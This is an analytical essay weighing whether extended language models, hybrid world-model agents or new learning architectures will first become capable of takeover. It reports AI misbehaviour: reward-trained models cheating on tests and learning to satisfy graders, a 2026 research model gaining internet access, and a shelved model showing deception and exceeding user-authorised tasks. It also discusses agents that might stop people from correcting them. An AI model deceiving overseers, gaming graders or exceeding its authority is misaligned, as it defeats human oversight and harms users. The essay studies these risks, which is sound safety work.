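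If the first two guesses are right, tens of thousands of people could build superintelligence soon after someone publishes the method, and rules aimed at large data centres would do little to stop them. The same guesses also make the forecast hard to test, because weak results from robots are no evidence against it if almost nothing separates an unimpressive system from a superintelligent one. In early 2026, Byrnes talked to Liron, host of the podcast Doom Debates, and compared language models to aeroplanes and the new AI to rockets. A better heat shield helps a rocket but not an aeroplane, so people who judge research by whether it improves language models could overlook progress towards the new AI.

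The claim about language models is easier to check. Byrnes illustrated their trouble with knowledge that exists only in the prompt by asking Liron to imagine a person who spends a year inventing a strange programming language and never puts it online. He expected an AI coding agent to use the language less well than its inventor. He conceded that language models had already done more than he would have guessed. They have since made progress on research problems, which makes it harder to defend his broad claim that they do badly in unfamiliar domains. His narrower claim that they can't keep building on their own discoveries for years remains open.

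Liron suggested a simple fix, in which software takes notes on what a language model learns and retrains the model every few days. Byrnes doubts this would work for long. If it did, he thinks the system would be just as dangerous as the new kind of AI, because learning from outcomes would gradually weaken the restraint the model learned from people. He concludes that developers can get either alignment or open-ended learning from such a model, but not both.

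### Extending language models

Seth Herd is more concerned about the systems that already exist. In *Will LLM agents become the first takeover-capable AGIs?*, Herd (2025) put the chance at roughly 60% and asked why so little safety work dealt with the specific problems of turning a language model into an autonomous agent. The reason may be that making the language model safe mostly makes the agent safe, but an agent also has memory, tools and repeated chances to act, so problems can appear that a single answer would never reveal.

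One commenter thought that agents might not need original ideas. If they could use tools reliably and follow established methods, they might keep improving AI systems until those systems had the missing abilities. The commenter added that human-led research could still be faster in the meantime.

It is hard to say how much of a language model's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning. Byrnes cited a paper to Liron which found that a model before reinforcement learning could usually reach the trained model's answers if it had a thousand attempts. Selecting one attempt in a thousand takes

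$$\log_2 1000 \approx 10 \text{ bits,}$$

far less than he credits to imitation. He added that work from outside the major companies may not reflect their best methods.

Even if the figure is right, ten bits is enough to matter for safety. If the reward favours something a model does once in a thousand attempts, such as cheating on a test, ten bits could turn it into something the model does nearly every time. Byrnes himself thinks that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 picked up some ruthlessness this way, and that companies have since learned to limit the damage.

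#### Warnings and incidents in 2026

Events later in the year suggest that the damage is not fully under control. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, because a research model had obtained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported increased deception and difficulty keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

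Neither case meets the definition of dangerous agency, because OpenAI was able to stop both models. The internet access may also be better evidence of weak containment than of any goal the model had. The test results on GPT-6.1 Astra are more worrying, because deceiving people and exceeding its authority are two of the habits that would make a sufficiently capable and persistent agent hard to stop.

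*'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026) reports that in November Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. The fear is that a model trained on grades learns to satisfy the grader, whether or not it has helped anyone. To do this, the model has to anticipate what the grader will notice, but it doesn't need an explicit world model because it can store that knowledge in the same weights that choose its actions.

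A limited search found no evidence that any of these OpenAI models uses a separate world model. This is weak evidence that they don't, since a company doesn't have to describe every component. If they work without one, then deception and unauthorised actions have already occurred under the approach that is safest according to the sceptical argument.

### Combining the two

Companies are working on both parts of a hybrid agent, but few have announced plans to combine them. IBM lists SIMA, Genie and Veo among Google DeepMind's efforts in this area. SIMA is an agent that follows instructions in virtual worlds, Genie generates worlds that a user can move around in, and Veo generates video. An agent like SIMA could practise or plan inside a world like Genie's, but DeepMind's work on both doesn't mean it will deploy them together.

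World Labs trained its September 2026 world model, Atlas, on text, images, video and 3D scenes in a single context, so the world model itself takes in text. World Labs says that world models can help robots plan (*Atlas*, 2026), but the tasks it lists for Atlas are generating, reconstructing and simulating scenes, so something else would still have to choose the actions.

The robot model JEPA Dots comes closer to a complete agent. A company developed it with researchers from Tsinghua and Stanford to solve a problem with adding language to a JEPA, according to 智东西's Chinese news report *智澄AI联合清华、斯坦福发布世界模型，参数仅3910万* (2026). If a robot reaches for a red cup with a blue cup also on the table, the model should predict the same result whichever cup the instruction mentioned. But mixing the instruction into the robot's picture of the scene can make the prediction change with the instruction.

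JEPA Dots keeps the two apart:

1. One vision network processes images from the robot's cameras.
2. A small language model with fixed weights turns the instruction into a code.
3. The prediction branch receives the past states and a given action, but never the instruction.
4. The action branch receives the past states and the instruction, and produces an action.

The model, which has about 39 million parameters, completed 84.9% of attempts at 40 simulated tasks, slightly above the results reported for two rival models. It had trained on those same tasks, so the score doesn't show whether it can handle new ones. For safety, the separation between the two branches is more interesting than the score, because an engineer can test whether the predictions are accurate without worrying that the robot's goal has biased them. However, the branches share a vision network and learn together, so retraining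 one for a new task could still affect the other.

#### The planning overhang

Language models could also make the agents that later replace them more dangerous. *LLMs as a Planning Overhang* (2024) argues that the first agent with goals of its own might plan well from the start if it can ask a language model how companies work, what people are likely to do and how to carry out a plan. People may then never get the long-expected period in which such agents understand little and plan badly, which would have given people time to learn from their mistakes. The essay calls the language model's stored ability an overhang because it would add to the new agent's power all at once.

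GPT-4's knowledge helped WorldCoder learn Sokoban far faster than conventional reinforcement learning could. This shows that a planner can use knowledge it didn't have to learn for itself, though we can't infer from a puzzle how large the effect would be in the real world.

The essay concludes that it might be better to speed up work on agents and slow down work on language models that plan, so that goal-directed agents arrive while the overhang is still small. One commenter objected that other developers would not stop when the cautious ones did, so the extra research would mainly bring dangerous agents closer. Another proposed banning agents that maximise goals and using language models with added software instead, and pointed out that society has managed not to clone people. Both objections look stronger now than in 2024. Companies have built language-model agents anyway, so the essay's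 distinction between harmless tools and dangerous agents no longer describes the choice developers face.

#### The case for smoother progress

Combining language models with new methods could instead make progress more gradual. A critic of Byrnes's forecast argued that researchers will have weak versions of any new method before they have a complete one, and will attach them to language models to make them useful. Each version would improve existing products a little, so people would have some warning of the change.

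The critic also doubts that the last stage would be quick. An early version might need a thousand times more computation than the brain to match top experts, and closing that gap would take time. The critic estimates that in Go, a program like AlphaZero needs roughly 30 to 300 times more computation to go from skilled human level to far beyond the best human.

Byrnes expects weak versions to add very little. He thinks the human cortex contains the essential method, and that language-model developers already use the brain's other tricks. He also thinks imitation could get in the way, because a person who automatically repeated whatever an expert said would learn less than one who stopped to ask what it meant. The critic replied that people do learn from imitation, and that engineers could adapt a new method to use human data even if the brain doesn't.

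Both sides could be partly right. If developers combine the methods early, progress is smoother but starts sooner. If they have to wait for a complete planner, it can immediately use the knowledge already in language models, so progress is more sudden. Which of these happens depends on whether an unfinished planner and a language model gain anything from each other. Existing hybrids give mixed evidence. Lookahead helped GPT-4o on websites, but added almost nothing to a newer model on desktop tasks. These results don't fit well with the idea that each partial planner brings a steady improvement, although a better planner than WebDreamer might do so.

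### How the three routes run together

The three categories are clearest for systems that nobody would worry about. A more capable system is likely to belong to several of them.

An agent's policy can itself learn to predict the environment. Qwen-AgentWorld became a better agent after training only as a simulator, and a theorem by Richens and colleagues implies that an agent competent at enough long tasks must have learned to predict its environment. Extending a language model far enough may therefore give it the abilities of a hybrid, but without a separate world model to inspect. Balestriero's LeWAM also combines acting and prediction in one model. With the same weights, it can act directly, like a reactive agent, or sample actions and compare their predicted results, and an operator chooses between these modes at each use.

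Replacements for language models also tend to contain them. A commenter on Herd's question asked what a dangerous agent without a language model would look like. SIMA had to learn to follow instructions in ordinary language, and AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for formal mathematics, started from a language model. JEPA Dots uses one only to encode instructions.

Herd's 60% estimate covers any agent whose models learned substantially from human language, including agents with added planning or memory systems. WebDreamer would qualify, so the estimate includes combining language models with other systems as well as extending them. Byrnes defines the new kind of AI by how it learns, not by its components. Someone could agree with both forecasts by expecting a language-model agent to become capable of takeover first and a system of Byrnes's kind to become superintelligent later.

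A description of an agent would be more useful if it recorded how much of the agent's behaviour comes from imitating people, how widely it searches for results, and whether anyone can examine its predictions before it acts, because two agents with the same components can differ in all of these.

### Which is likelier to come first

Extending language models is the most likely route to the first agent capable of serious harm. Agents built this way already do long pieces of commercial work, while the best JEPA robots still fail many laboratory tasks. In early 2026 Liron, a software engineer, described coding agents finishing in half an hour what would have taken a whole weekend. *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that investors are also committing trillions of dollars to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, compared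 with about one billion for AMI Labs.

Companies could combine language models with world models very quickly once the benefit is worth the cost, because they can add lookahead to a strong language-model agent without retraining it. They might do this first for actions that are hard to undo, or for robots, where trial and error breaks things. The main reason they haven't done it more widely seems to be that the gains are small.

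Replacement would come first only if language models stall before they become dangerous, or if a breakthrough of the kind Byrnes expects arrives within a few years. A stall looks less likely than it did when he wrote his forecast. Such a breakthrough is very hard to rule out, because if he is right, there would be little warning. Language-model agents might also discover the new method themselves. Byrnes doubts they will, but says it would make little difference to the danger afterwards.

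### Which would be more dangerous

At the same level of ability, replacement would probably be the most dangerous route. Its planner has no human habits, so its behaviour depends almost entirely on a cost function that nobody yet knows how to write. LeCun's design keeps that function in a separate module, which makes it as easy to test as a separate value function, but a very capable actor could still find plans that nobody tested.

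A hybrid agent starts from a language model that learned human restraint, and a small search preserves much of that restraint. On the podcast, Liron objects to relying on this because once someone has built a powerful planner, other people can copy it and leave out the friendly language model. Keeping the two separate makes a hybrid easier to inspect, but it also makes the planner easier to reuse for another goal. An optimist could answer that hybrids with friendly language models would protect everyone from the rest. Byrnes calls this dubious, and he also doubts that those language models would stay friendly.

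The danger of extending a language model depends on how much the model learns from its own results. If it does so continually, Byrnes sees no safety advantage over the new AI that he fears. Someone who expects developers to take this path replied that it would at least produce intermediate systems with most, but not all, of the dangerous abilities, and that researchers could test alignment methods on them. GPT-6.1 Astra may be an early example, since OpenAI found its faults in testing and held it back. The same person worried that methods that worked on every earlier system could fail when developers add the last missing ability, and that the agent might then be able to stop anyone from trying again.
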